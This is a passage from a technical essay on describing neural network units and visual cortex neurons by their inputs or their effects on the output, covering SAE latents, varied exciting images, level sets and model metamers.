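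| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three | 66.6 / 64.9 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

The neuron results provide the clearest support for the output view. Given a description of what activates a neuron, the judge was correct 36.9% of the time, barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. It did better with output-based descriptions but was still wrong more than half the time. For the Gemma latents, input-based descriptions did moderately better on the input test and output-based descriptions did moderately better on the output test. The combined description outperformed each individual method on both tests.

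The Llama latents don't fit this pattern. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that output-based methods score highest on the output test for all models and feature types, but on these latents TokenChange only ties with the activating texts and VocabProj does worse. They acknowledge that the output test is fairly noisy. The input scores are also hard to compare across columns. A latent is inactive on most text, and a description fails if none of its ten sentences activates the latent. A neuron usually has some activation, so even a useless description of one could pass about half the time.

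Researchers have since adopted both tests, for example in *SAEExplainer* (2026). In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that 38% of the explanations from one widely used automated pipeline failed, and list misidentified output features among the causes.

### How often the two descriptions differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the activating-text (input) and VocabProj (output) descriptions of 100 Gemma latents by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

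Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in *From Input to Output*. They used an AI agent that writes separate input and output descriptions and revises them for up to ten rounds. Of 215 Gemma latents for which both descriptions passed the team's tests, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. One latent, for instance, responds to tourism and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The standard for sameness was strict, so the 70.7% also includes a latent that responds to legal citations and promotes words like "statutes" and "enacted". Only 7% of the 215 had no established connection between input and output. One of these responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

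The agent's output descriptions scored 66.7% on the team's measure, against 27.8% for TokenChange. However, the agent could see its score and revise its descriptions, while TokenChange writes each description only once. The agent also used about 157 times as many tokens per latent.

A latent's position in the network explains some of the difference. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent two scores based on the 20 tokens that d most promotes according to the VocabProj calculation. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are among the 20. The output score measures how likely the model is to produce one of the 20 when the latent is amplified. In two Gemma models, latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, and latents in the last third showed the reverse. Latents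 in between scored low on both.

One early latent activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately did not steer the text towards that word, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. Amplifying a late latent with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. The input score of 0 means only that the tokens that activate this latent are not the ones it promotes. Those tokens may still follow a regular pattern. This mismatch is natural in a late layer, which has to prepare the next word.

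If descriptions based on effects are better for controlling a model, choosing latents by output score should improve steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over other researchers' published scores on AxBench, a standard steering benchmark. Compared with their own run without the selection, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (21%). Prompting alone scored above 1.07 in both layers.

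The result may not carry over to other models. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller Gemma model, and their figures imply that selecting by output score did about 6% worse than no selection. Selecting with the agent's input and output descriptions did 23% better than no selection.

In some systems, describing a feature by its input and by its effect on the output gives matching results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited road scenes by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian. The latents that became more active after these edits also tended to increase braking when amplified directly. The comparison covers only the latents that responded most to each edit, and a driving model has far fewer possible outputs than a language model. Still, the result suggests that the gap between input and output meanings depends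 on the network and the task.

### What effects leave out

Suppose that y is one of the model's logits. For a small activation, a unit's contribution to y on input x is roughly

f(x) · ∂y/∂f.

Output-based methods estimate the derivative of the output with respect to a feature's activation, and input-based methods estimate the activation itself, f(x). A feature contributes to the output only when both are nonzero, however powerful its effect or clear the category of inputs that activates it. Someone who knew only that a latent promotes "whilst" and "enquiry" would expect it to be active in British writing, not on the word "progress".

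The derivative can also vary with the input, because later layers combine the unit's activation with information from the rest of the text. An average over random passages hides this variation, and most of those passages would not normally activate the unit. Liu and colleagues therefore amplify each latent in texts that already activate it, so they need input-side information before they can measure the effect properly.

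A reader of the Apollo post also pointed out that knowing everything about how a classifier separates A from B doesn't tell us whether it is safe until we know what A and B are. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend describing both the causes and the effects of a unit where possible. Some automated pipelines now do so. For example, *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives its explainer model a latent's activating texts, the ten tokens it most promotes and the ten it most suppresses. Latents in deep layers that mainly affect the next token get names of the form "Say X" or "Don't Say X".

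A feature's effects on the output can also help identify inputs that activate it. In some of the Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of the latents are "dead", meaning that no text in the reference dataset activates them, so they have no input-based description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 dead latents using the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the latents from SAEs trained on the model's main internal state, but only 9% of those from SAEs trained on the output of its MLP blocks, which are one component of each layer. For most of the latents that were activated, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Each latent was tested with about 1,600 prompts, so some of the successes may be due more to the number of attempts than to the choice of tokens.

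## How far a preferred input misdescribes real neurons

The textbook complex cell shows that a preferred input can fail to reveal what a unit ignores, but not how often this happens in a real brain. If most neurons resemble simple cells, one preferred image would be nearly enough to describe each of them. Ding and colleagues tested this most directly, in mouse V1. They used digital twins to design images that should all excite a given neuron while differing from one another as much as possible, then tested the images on the same neuron in the living animal.

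### From recording to replay

On the first day, an awake mouse viewed thousands of photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded its V1 neurons, which carried a protein that glows when a cell is active. Overnight, the team trained four copies of a small network from different random starting weights and used their average prediction to design images. On the second day, they showed these images to the same mouse. They counted a cell from each day as the same neuron only if the two lay within 10 micrometres of each other, responded similarly to 100 repeated photographs and looked alike to a human checker. On average, 56% of the tested neurons passed.

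For each neuron, the team first found the preferred input x* by activation maximization. They then adapted the algorithm of Cadena and colleagues. The search starts from 20 copies of x*, each with different random noise added, and minimizes

(1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − f(xᵢ)/f(x*), 0) − λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term penalizes any image whose predicted activation is below 85% of the maximum, and gives no reward for going higher. The second is that algorithm's diversity term, except that the distance d compares pixel values within the receptive field. All the images have the same average brightness and contrast. The team used the largest λ that kept every image's predicted activation above 85% of the maximum. They call these images varied exciting inputs.

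Pixel distance might count differences too fine for a mouse to see. To check, the team took two of the images for each neuron and used the activity of all the recorded neurons to predict which one the mouse was viewing. The median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% by chance.

### Responses to the varied images

Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the preferred input. The team compared them with two sets of control images, one made by changing the preferred input in random directions and the other chosen from more than 40 million patches of photographs. Every control image was closer to the preferred input, in pixels, than any of the varied images. Yet in 318 neurons the randomly changed images produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and the photographs 63%, which is roughly 41% and 47% of the response to the preferred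 input.

Someone who had only the preferred input and judged new images by their pixel similarity to it would therefore rank the controls above the varied images, and would usually be wrong. The neuron's response depends on the direction in which an image differs from the preferred input, and a single picture doesn't show which directions keep the response strong.

The varied images are probably less effective than the 85% threshold suggests. In two mice, the team showed ten images per neuron 20 times each, and 18.4% of the 1,490 images produced responses significantly below 85% of the best response. Others may also have fallen short, because responses vary so much between showings that 20 showings often fail to reveal a shortfall. When Ding and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated that individual images typically produced 64 to 73% of the best response. The invariances are real, but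 the neurons' responses weaken along them faster than the twin predicts.

### A receptive field in two parts

For some neurons, the 20 images looked like crops from a single texture. For many others, only part of the image varied in this way, while the rest showed the same pattern every time. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance, and tested it by building images from a recipe:

x = m_F · x* + m_V · T.

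The mask m_F keeps the fixed part of the preferred input. The mask m_V fills the remaining area with a randomly placed crop of T, a larger texture that the team optimized so its crops would activate the neuron. To locate the variable part, they took the pixels that differed most across the 20 images, tried several sizes for this region, and kept the size that best balanced predicted activation against diversity. For comparison, they also made images in which the texture filled the whole receptive field.

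When the team showed the mice both kinds of image, the two-part images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, and the full-texture images produced 31%. These neurons tolerate shifts in one part of the receptive field but require a particular pattern in the other, so calling them texture detectors would be as misleading as describing them by one picture.

The team then removed or replaced each part. Blanking the fixed part of the preferred input left 74% of the response, while blanking the variable part left 33%. The blanking was incomplete, so both parts may matter more than these figures suggest. In the two-part images, putting random photograph patches in the fixed part reduced the response to 55%, and putting a texture optimized for another neuron in the variable part reduced it to 74%. The last figure is surprisingly high, given that the variable part accounts for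 most of the response. These neurons may respond to a broader family of textures than the recipe implies.

A two-part receptive field could also be an artefact of the microscope mixing light from two neighbouring cells, with each cell contributing one part. However, electrode recordings from six mice gave similar degrees of invariance, and neurons with more signs of contamination by other cells were no more invariant. Eye movements could also create apparent tolerance to shifts, because they move the image across the retina, but the results were stable when the team trained twins only on trials in which the pupil had hardly moved.

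Ding and colleagues suggest that the two parts help the mouse find the edges of objects. In 77% of neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. The team also took photographs of birds, replaced the bird and the background with stripes, and ran the resulting images through the twin. There, 99.1% of neurons responded most to an image with a boundary between two kinds of stripes. Three quarters of the images had such a boundary, but most simulated simple and complex cells still preferred uniform stripes. The preferred input of a two-part neuron contains both patterns, but someone who sees only that image has no reason to think the boundary between them is important.

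### How typical the tested neurons are

The team computed each neuron's diversity index from the average distance between its 20 images, scaled so that an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The scores of the 10,228 neurons they analyzed formed a continuum. Some neurons had 20 nearly identical images, and for these the preferred input is a good summary of everything that strongly excites the neuron. Only a small subset looked like textbook complex cells. Even when a neuron's images were more diverse, they strongly resembled its preferred input, so a single image usually shows roughly what excites the neuron.

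The replay tests favoured neurons with large invariances. In nine of 14 mice, the team chose neurons from the upper half of those whose images were more diverse than the size of their receptive field would predict. In the other five, they chose at random among neurons that responded reliably and that the twin predicted well, and they report that the findings held there too. If anything, the selection makes the 75% figure harder to reach, since 20 near-copies of the preferred input would excite even a neuron with no invariance. But the tested neurons can't be used to estimate how common large invariances are.

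A second index gives a better idea of the typical neuron, because the team computed it for 1,200 randomly selected neurons. It measures how much predicted activation remains, on average, as texture crops fill more and more of the receptive field. The median was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for real neurons and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. By this measure, the typical neuron is about a third of the way from simple to complex, so its preferred input leaves out a substantial amount, but much less than a complex cell's does.

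Neither index is precise for an individual neuron. In three more mice, the team built two twins of the same neurons, one from responses to photographs and one from the predictions of another model trained on video. The correlation between the twins was only 0.46 for the diversity index and 0.66 for the two-part index.

Some anatomical evidence also suggests that the diversity index reflects how the cortex is wired. In MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from mouse neurons with a map of their connections, the index rose by an average of 0.16 from the neuron sending a signal to the one receiving it, compared with 0.14 between neurons whose branches ran close together without connecting. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that cells become invariant by pooling the outputs of less invariant ones. But the difference is small, and the data include only 19 sending neurons.

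### What replay can't detect

When researchers show the mouse the images selected using its digital twin, they can find cases where the twin predicted a strong response but the neuron responded weakly. They can't find the opposite error, because they don't test images for which the twin wrongly predicted a weak response. The experiments therefore confirm some invariances but could miss others.

Ding and colleagues tested whether their images depended on the method used to generate them. For 97 neurons, they varied the starting images, the network's initial weights and architecture, the measure of distance and the search algorithm. The new images remained similar to the originals. But all the networks learned from the same recordings, so they may share the same errors.

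Models that predict neurons about equally well can also differ internally. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight network architectures on the same mouse V1 recordings. Two of them predicted the neurons almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, but a simple classifier could identify the orientation of a striped pattern from one network's internal activity 78% of the time and from the other's only 61%. The study compared the networks' hidden units, not the images that each network would predict to be exciting, so it is a reason for caution about the varied images but not direct evidence against them.

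*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* cites a finding that the last layers of standard image-recognition networks treat some images as equivalent even though people and other networks can't recognize them. A twin built on those layers could attribute the same odd invariances to a neuron. This is less of a concern for the mouse twin, whose three convolutional layers were trained on the recordings.

### Strong responses are rare

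Ding and colleagues ran 41 million patches of photographs through the twin to see how often natural images strongly excite a neuron. They first matched the patches' brightness and contrast to those of the preferred input. Only 0.006% of the patches, about one in 17,000, reached 85% of the maximum, and only 0.17% reached 64%. The rate differs greatly between neurons. If 0.006% is an average over neurons, it corresponds to about 2,500 patches per neuron, but 63% of neurons had 20 or fewer.

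The patches that did reach 85% looked much like the varied images, though they were less diverse. This suggests that the synthetic images show invariances that occur in nature. But the near-peak set has the same problem as an atypical optimum, because both describe inputs that the neuron rarely receives.

A neuron's strongest responses can be important even if they are rare, just as a smoke alarm is best described by what sets it off, though it is almost always silent. But unlike the alarm, a neuron also sends weaker responses to other cells, and these are much more frequent. To know what a neuron usually contributes, one has to know which images produce 20% or 50% of its maximum response, and neither the preferred input nor the near-peak set includes those images.

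### Features that suppress a neuron

Both descriptions also omit what lowers a neuron's activity. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied this with digital twins of neurons in macaque V1 and V4. They searched 1.2 million photographs for those that activated each neuron least, and also optimized images to minimize its activation. Suppression is visible only if a neuron fires at baseline, so they focused on neurons whose responses varied both above and below baseline. These were 315 of the 443 well-predicted neurons in V1 and 168 of the 205 in V4.

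For 281 of the 315 V1 neurons and all 168 V4 neurons, the least activating photographs resembled one another more than random photographs do. A V1 neuron's suppressive pattern could differ from its preferred one in orientation, stripe width and texture at once. The classical models don't predict this. The images that least activate a simulated simple cell are phase-shifted versions of its preferred pattern, and those that least activate a simulated complex cell have nothing obvious in common. The team also found suppressive features in three visual areas of the mouse.

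A made-up unit shows why the other descriptions miss this. For images x of length 1, and patterns a and b that are at right angles and also have length 1, let

f(x) = 10 + 8 max(0, a · x) − 6 max(0, b · x).

The unit's baseline activation is 10. Pattern a raises it to 18 and pattern b lowers it to 4. As with the earlier unit x₁² / (1 + x₂²), the preferred input contains none of the suppressive pattern, b, and the only sign of b in the near-peak set is that the set extends less far in that direction. At a threshold of 85%, every image in the set produces an activation above 15, so someone looking through them would not learn that b pushes the unit below its baseline.

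Karantzas and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from the twins. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, tested the same idea in living neurons. They used models of macaque V4 neurons to pick the ten most and ten least activating of 500,000 photographs for each neuron, then showed them to the monkey. For the median neuron, the response to the predicted least activating photographs was at about the 5th percentile of responses to random photographs, and the response to the predicted most activating ones was above the 98th. The least activating photographs also reduced firing below the level for a blank grey screen, so they suppress the neurons rather than just lacking the preferred feature.

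Gondur and colleagues then tested whether the suppressive images help predict a neuron's other responses. They trained new networks to imitate the V4 models, and these networks predicted responses to random photographs better when trained on both preferred and suppressive images than on preferred images alone. People inferring a V4 neuron's behaviour from example images also relied on the suppressive ones, but not when inferring the behaviour of units in an artificial network. One likely reason is that many artificial units have a cut-off at zero, so their output can't show suppression once they are inactive.

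In the reviews that eLife published of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, one reviewer objected that tuned suppression was already well known, as illustrated by the suppressive filters that Rust and colleagues found in V1. The reviewer also worried that the twins predicted only about half of the V4 neurons well, and that nobody had checked their responses to the large set of photographs. The team replied that it had analyzed only well-predicted neurons and had confirmed the extreme images with independently trained models. The replay by Gondur and colleagues answers part of the concern about the twins for V4. The objection about tuned suppression concerns novelty, and a description that omits such suppression has the same problem whether or not the finding is new.

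### An experiment on how common large invariances are

The existing replays can't be used to estimate the share of neurons with large invariances, mainly because the team chose many of the neurons for their diversity and used the twin to set how different the images would be. A better experiment would select neurons at random from all those that respond reliably, including ones that the twin predicts poorly. It would show each neuron sets of varied images at fixed distances from its preferred input, up to the distance typical of an ideal complex cell, and measure how the response changes with distance. The share of neurons that still respond at, say, 85% of their maximum at the largest distance would directly estimate how common large invariances are.

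Such an experiment would need many more showings. If the images in the test by Ding and colleagues produced about 70% of the best response, 20 showings would detect the shortfall only 18% of the time. By the usual approximation, detecting it 80% of the time would take about 11 times as many, or 220 showings. At the pace of the first day's recording, 220 showings would take a little over three minutes for one image and more than an hour for a set of 20 images. Spreading the 220 showings over all the images at one distance would take about three minutes per distance, plus a similar time for the preferred input, but would give less information about each image.

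This would still miss the invariances that the twin fails to predict. To find those, researchers would have to use the neuron's measured responses to guide the search. The algorithm in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* doesn't need gradients, so in principle it could work directly with recordings. A low response at large distances in the first experiment would rule out only the images the twin proposed. If a direct search also failed, that would be much better evidence that the neuron has no large invariance.

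## Whether the full set can be found and put into words

Varied images can excite the same mouse neuron, so a single picture can leave out a good deal of what the neuron responds to. That doesn't mean anyone could replace the picture with the full set of equally activating images. The set might be too large to search, and its images might have nothing in common that a person could name.

### The size of a level set

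Suppose a unit's activation f is a smooth function of d pixel values. A small change v to the image x alters the activation by about ∇f(x) · v, so the activation stays almost unchanged along the d − 1 independent directions at right angles to the gradient. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* that a level set, the set of all images with the same activation, is a surface with d − 1 dimensions whenever the gradient is nonzero everywhere on it. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the surface has 150,527 dimensions. But at an isolated peak, the level set can shrink to a point, and where a cut-off sets a unit's activation to zero, the images with zero activation fill a region with all d dimensions.

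A list of all the level sets and their activations fully describes how the unit responds, because for any image one could find the level set that contains it and read off the activation. The list is therefore the function f in another form, and it is no shorter than f.

A very large set can still have a short description. The energy model's level sets are as large as any other unit's, but each consists of all images x for which (a · x)² + (b · x)² has a given value. For a deep unit, the only such formula is usually the network itself. Any description of the unit that a person can use will leave something out, so the practical choice is between partial descriptions.

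### Contour maps of neurons

In *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce call a full description of such a surface intractable, so they examined two-dimensional slices, where a level set is a contour line. They recorded from V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (IT) of monkeys. For each recording site, they evolved a picture that made the site fire strongly, using an image generator that turns 4,096 numbers into a picture. To map the firing rate around this peak, they took the three directions in which the search had moved most, laid a grid over a hemisphere in that space, and showed the monkey the picture at each grid point.

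Wang and Ponce made 90 such maps. On each, they drew contours at 21 levels and counted the closed loops and open lines at each level. They also noted how far down from the peak the contour remained a single loop. The landscape is one simple hill down to that level, below which the contour either runs off the edge of the map or takes in a second hill. The single loop tended to last further down in later areas, with a rank correlation of −0.57 between its lowest level and the area's place in the sequence V1, V4, IT. More IT maps showed one sharp, isolated peak, while more V1 maps showed several peaks on high ground. Maps from an artificial network changed with depth in a similar way.

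However, a slice can make a connected set of images look disconnected. If the strongly activating images form a horseshoe, a slice across its two arms shows two separate peaks, although a path outside the slice connects them.

One IT neuron had a contour that was easy to describe. Its preferred picture was a round, red-pink object. Along the contour at 80% of the maximum, the object kept roughly the same shape while its colour went around the colour wheel. In the same session, the neuron also responded to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, though less strongly than to its preferred picture. Someone who saw only the preferred picture would probably have thought the neuron needed red.

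More often, Wang and Ponce found no easy label for the change along a contour. They attribute this to a unit responding to several features at once, so that more of one can make up for less of another. Suppose a unit adds up how red, how round and how large an object is. Along one of its contours, the object might become redder and less round, then larger and paler. English has words for each property but not for how much of one makes up for a loss of another. The slices also followed the path of a search, so there was no particular reason for a contour to line up with a named property, and the colour wheel may have been partly luck.

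### Separate peaks or one connected set

An artificial network allows a much wider search. Wang and Ponce used a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples and chose 60 units in each of six layers. For each unit, they first found a preferred picture x*, then looked for pictures G(z) from the generator that minimized

|f(G(z)) − c| + β D(G(z), x*).

The first part holds the activation at a chosen level c. D is a perceptual distance, which compares two images by the activations they cause in a trained network. A positive β favours pictures close to the peak, and a negative β favours distant ones. There were 792,000 searches in total, covering 11 levels and five kinds of search, with 40 repeats.

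Some of the searches for distant pictures started at the peak, and others started at random points. If the level set were in one piece and every search succeeded, both kinds should reach equally far. The searches from random points reached further in every layer. They reached 1.53 and 1.62 times as far in two middle layers, and the ratio was larger in higher layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that the units have several separate peaks, which are more isolated in later layers. This assumes that a search starting at the peak can explore everything connected to it. If such a search got stuck partway along a ridge, the ratio would also be above 1.

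They also measured how stretched a single peak is by dividing the distance to the furthest picture at a given activation level by the distance to the nearest. If the activation falls by ½κt² at distance t along a direction with curvature κ, it has dropped by Δ at t = √(2Δ/κ), so this ratio is the square root of the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Near the top of the network, it averaged 1.77, so the steepest direction was only about three times as curved as the flattest. It was larger in middle layers because some directions were almost flat.

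If the ratio were exactly 1, the images at a given level would form a sphere around the peak, at least by this measure of distance, and one picture and a radius would describe thousands of dimensions. Close to one peak, a single preferred image seems to leave out less in deeper layers than in the middle layers, which complicates Cadena and colleagues' expectation that it leaves out more in deeper layers. However, the image doesn't describe the other peaks, which are further away. The perceptual distance may account for part of the roundness, because it gives little weight to changes that trained vision networks ignore, and those changes are the most likely to form flat directions.

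Other researchers have searched pixel space without a generator and found connected sets. Balasubramanian and colleagues start from one photograph, such as a goose, and move towards another, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high. If Δ is the difference between the target and the current image, and g is the gradient of the network's error on "goose", each step is

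x ← x + η(Δ − g (g · Δ)/‖g‖²).

Subtracting the part of Δ along g leaves a step that shouldn't change the confidence. A small extra step against g makes up for any loss caused by curvature. The search ends at an image that looks like the terrier to a person but that the network still classifies as a goose with high confidence. The search worked for all 20 ordered pairs of five photographs, in both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the goose to the final image. If there are such lines from the goose towards almost any other photograph, the high-confidence set is shaped like a star with an enormous number of arms.

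Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, studied paths between two photographs of the same class. Blending one photograph into the other usually fails to keep the network's probability for that class high. For the median of 5,000 pairs, their figures imply that it dropped to about 17% at some point along the path. In an example with two pictures of jackfruit, they adjusted the worst blend, moving only at right angles to the line between the photographs. The adjusted image looked nearly identical to the original blend, since the adjustment changed no pixel by more than 5% of the brightest pixel value. A path through the adjusted image kept the probability at about 99.9% throughout. They also found such paths in untrained networks, and conjecture that the paths result from high-dimensional geometry, which offers so many directions that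 there is nearly always a way around a region of low probability.

These results are compatible with the finding of separate peaks because they concern different sets. Both pixel-space studies hold a class probability constant. Once a class's score is well above the others, its probability stays near 100% even if the score varies a lot, so the activation of the unit that gives the score could rise and fall along the path. The paths also pass through images with faint added patterns that a generator trained on natural pictures may be unable to produce. A set that is in one piece when every pixel pattern is allowed can therefore split into several when only natural-looking images are allowed. The number of peaks depends on the unit and the space researchers search.

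### Stretch-and-Squeeze

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Lorenzo Tausani and colleagues propose a search method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It starts from a reference image, usually the unit's preferred input, and searches for a new image that differs from the reference as much as possible ("stretch") while keeping the unit's activation as close as possible to its activation for the reference ("squeeze"). The difference between the images is measured either in pixels or in the activations of a chosen layer. The same method gives adversarial examples when the objectives are swapped, so that the image stays close to the reference while the unit's activation changes as much as possible.

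The search ranks images by whether any other image is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Among images that no other image beats in this sense, it prefers those with activations closest to the reference. This ranking doesn't require a weight such as λ, because it never adds the two objectives together. An evolutionary algorithm then uses the best 30% of each group of 50 images to produce the next group.

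Tausani and colleagues applied it to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, each representing a class of object. When they stretched the images in pixel space, the resulting images were further from the preferred input than two typical photographs are from each other. Activation fell by 34% on average, which they describe as a minor drop. Large rotations, shifts and changes of scale reduced the activation more, even though they left the image closer to the preferred input.

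A unit that keeps 66% of its activation is not invariant in the sense of a level set, so the case for calling these images invariant rests on a comparison with photographs. The team stopped a search once at least 90% of the current images activated the unit as strongly as the best of 1.2 million photographs, or after 500 rounds. In pixel space, 63% of the searches on this network reached the 500-round limit, but even those ended at an average of 85% of the best photograph's activation. The synthetic preferred input evidently activates a unit much more than any photograph does, so an image can activate the unit much less than that input and still do so about as strongly as a very good photograph.

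Stretching in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching in a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, and stretching in a late layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. A simple classifier told the three groups apart well above chance, so the labels aren't purely subjective. But Tausani and colleagues call the labels approximate, because the changes are too complex to capture in words. Stretching in pixels, for example, also altered the size of objects.

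For a unit that responds to chickadees, they estimated the number of dimensions from 500 images per layer. Principal component analysis gave 230 to 340, and a method that allows the set to be curved gave 10 to 30. The generator has 4,096 inputs, so by the dimension argument a level set should have 4,095 dimensions. The lower estimates probably describe only the outer edge of the set, where the search ends up, and such methods also tend to give low figures when a few hundred points sample a space with many dimensions. Even ten dimensions would be too many to cover with a grid, since ten steps along each would require ten billion images.

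To test whether the images still showed the right object, the team stretched photographs from 12 categories and showed them to 25 people. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, and the person then picked one of the 12 categories. People recognized the adversarially trained network's images more often than the standard network's. Their accuracy on the adversarially trained network's images fell as the team stretched them in deeper layers. For the standard network, accuracy was highest on images stretched in the late layer. People recognized the adversarially trained network's preferred inputs about as well as real photographs, so the preferred inputs alone would have suggested that people and the network agree better than they do. Other adversarially trained networks made choices much like people's, while standard networks were less consistent.

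### Images that only the network treats as the same

Stretch-and-Squeeze holds one unit's activation roughly constant, while a stricter test holds a whole layer's activations constant. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded all the activations that a photograph causes in one layer, then adjusted random noise until it caused nearly the same activations. They call the result a model metamer, after the physically different colours that look identical to people. A perfect metamer would also cause the same activations as the photograph in every later layer, because those layers would receive the same input.

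If people ignored the same differences as the network, they would recognize the metamer as the same kind of object. Feather and colleagues tested this for ten image-recognition networks by asking people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers were easy to recognize, but accuracy fell for later layers and came close to chance for the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. Metamers from two speech-recognition networks also sounded like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels were hard to recognize too. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognize, though never as easy as photographs.

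This matters for single units because a metamer belongs to the level set of every unit in the matched layer. Matching m units in a network with d inputs usually leaves d − m dimensions, so matching all 1,000 output units of a network with 150,528 inputs would usually leave 149,528. Each unit's level set contains all the images that match on every unit, and many more. If a large share of these images look like noise, no phrase about visible objects can describe the whole set.

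A network can predict brain activity well even if people can't recognize its metamers. Three of the first five networks that Feather and colleagues tested ranked in the top four on a benchmark for predicting responses in the visual cortex, but people couldn't recognize the metamers made from their late layers.

Much of the problem seems to be specific to each network, since other networks also failed to recognize the metamers that people failed to recognize. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that late-layer metamers can look natural if the search switches between several networks every few steps. This keeps the invariances that the networks share, which are more likely to reflect the task, and removes those peculiar to one network. The method is therefore good for studying what object recognition requires, but it leaves out part of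 what one particular network does.

Tausani and colleagues compared metamers with their own images, starting from the same 120 photographs. The table shows how often other adversarially trained networks chose the right category out of 12. Guessing would be right 8% of the time.

| Network and method | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, metamers | 98.9% | 88.3% | 12.1% |
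| Standard, Stretch-and-Squeeze | 22.4% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| Adversarially trained, metamers | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Adversarially trained, Stretch-and-Squeeze | 93.6% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

For the standard network, the two methods give opposite trends. Tausani and colleagues explain this by saying that a metamer stays near its photograph in the chosen layer, while their method pushes the image as far away as the unit allows. That difference is real, but they also made their images with a generator trained on natural pictures, while the metamers were made with the original procedure, without such a generator. The standard network's late-layer metamers were also poor matches. Their average distance from the reference in that layer was 357, compared with 385 between two photographs of the same class. Making metamers with the same generator would show how much of the contrast comes from it.

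### What counts as equal

The studies use the word "invariant" for quite different sets of images.

| Method | Responses that count as equal | Measure of difference | Images allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six varied images for units in VGG-19 | Average of at least 90% of the maximum | Activations in the preceding layer | Favours those probable under a model of photographs |
| Twenty varied images for mouse neurons | At least 85% predicted for each; 75% measured on average | Pixels | Fixed brightness and contrast |
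| Level-set searches | Any chosen share of the maximum | Perceptual distance | Output of a generator |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze | No fixed limit; 66% on average for stretching in pixels | Pixels or a chosen layer | Output of a generator |
| Metamers | All activations in a layer nearly the same | None | Any |

The threshold can greatly affect how varied the set looks, even for a unit with a single linear filter. If all images have the same fixed length, two images that each produce a share p of the maximum response, and depart from the best image in opposite directions, have a similarity of 2p² − 1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity is 0.62 at 90% of the maximum, 0.45 at 85%, and −0.13 at 66%. At 66%, then, a unit that only matches one template would have pairs of "invariant" images that don't resemble each other pixel by pixel. Stretch-and-Squeeze doesn't fix the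 length, so these figures apply to it only loosely, but a diverse set is still little evidence of invariance without a baseline. The simplest baseline is to run the same search on a unit with one filter.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve every problem, because an invariance may not keep the response constant. Ding and colleagues point out that IT neurons often respond less when an object moves or changes size, but their responses to different objects keep the same order. If a cell responds more to faces than to cups at every position, it is natural to call its preference invariant to position. Its level sets would not show this, since a face at the edge of the receptive field might give the same response as a cup in the centre.

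The measure of difference determines which members of a set the search returns. Images far from the reference can still be similar to one another. When Tausani and colleagues maximized pixel distance from the reference for the standard network, the resulting images were closer to one another than two photographs of the same class are. This makes sense because the images furthest from a bright picture are all dark. The batch method of Cadena and colleagues avoids this problem by rewarding distance between the generated images.

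How much the choice of measure matters probably depends on the unit. Changing the measure made little difference for the mouse V1 neurons that Ding and colleagues studied. An output unit of a deep network tolerates many more kinds of change, so the measure has more to select from.

Researchers also disagree about generators. Feather and colleagues deliberately avoided any preference for natural images, because it would hide the differences between networks and people they wanted to find. When they added a penalty for rough images, the metamers became easier to recognize without any change to the network. Tausani and colleagues wanted realistic images but chose an older generator, because modern ones might add photographic detail that the unit doesn't respond to. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. A generator helps show how a unit behaves on ordinary pictures but makes it harder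 to find strange inputs that also activate the unit.

### What a sample can establish

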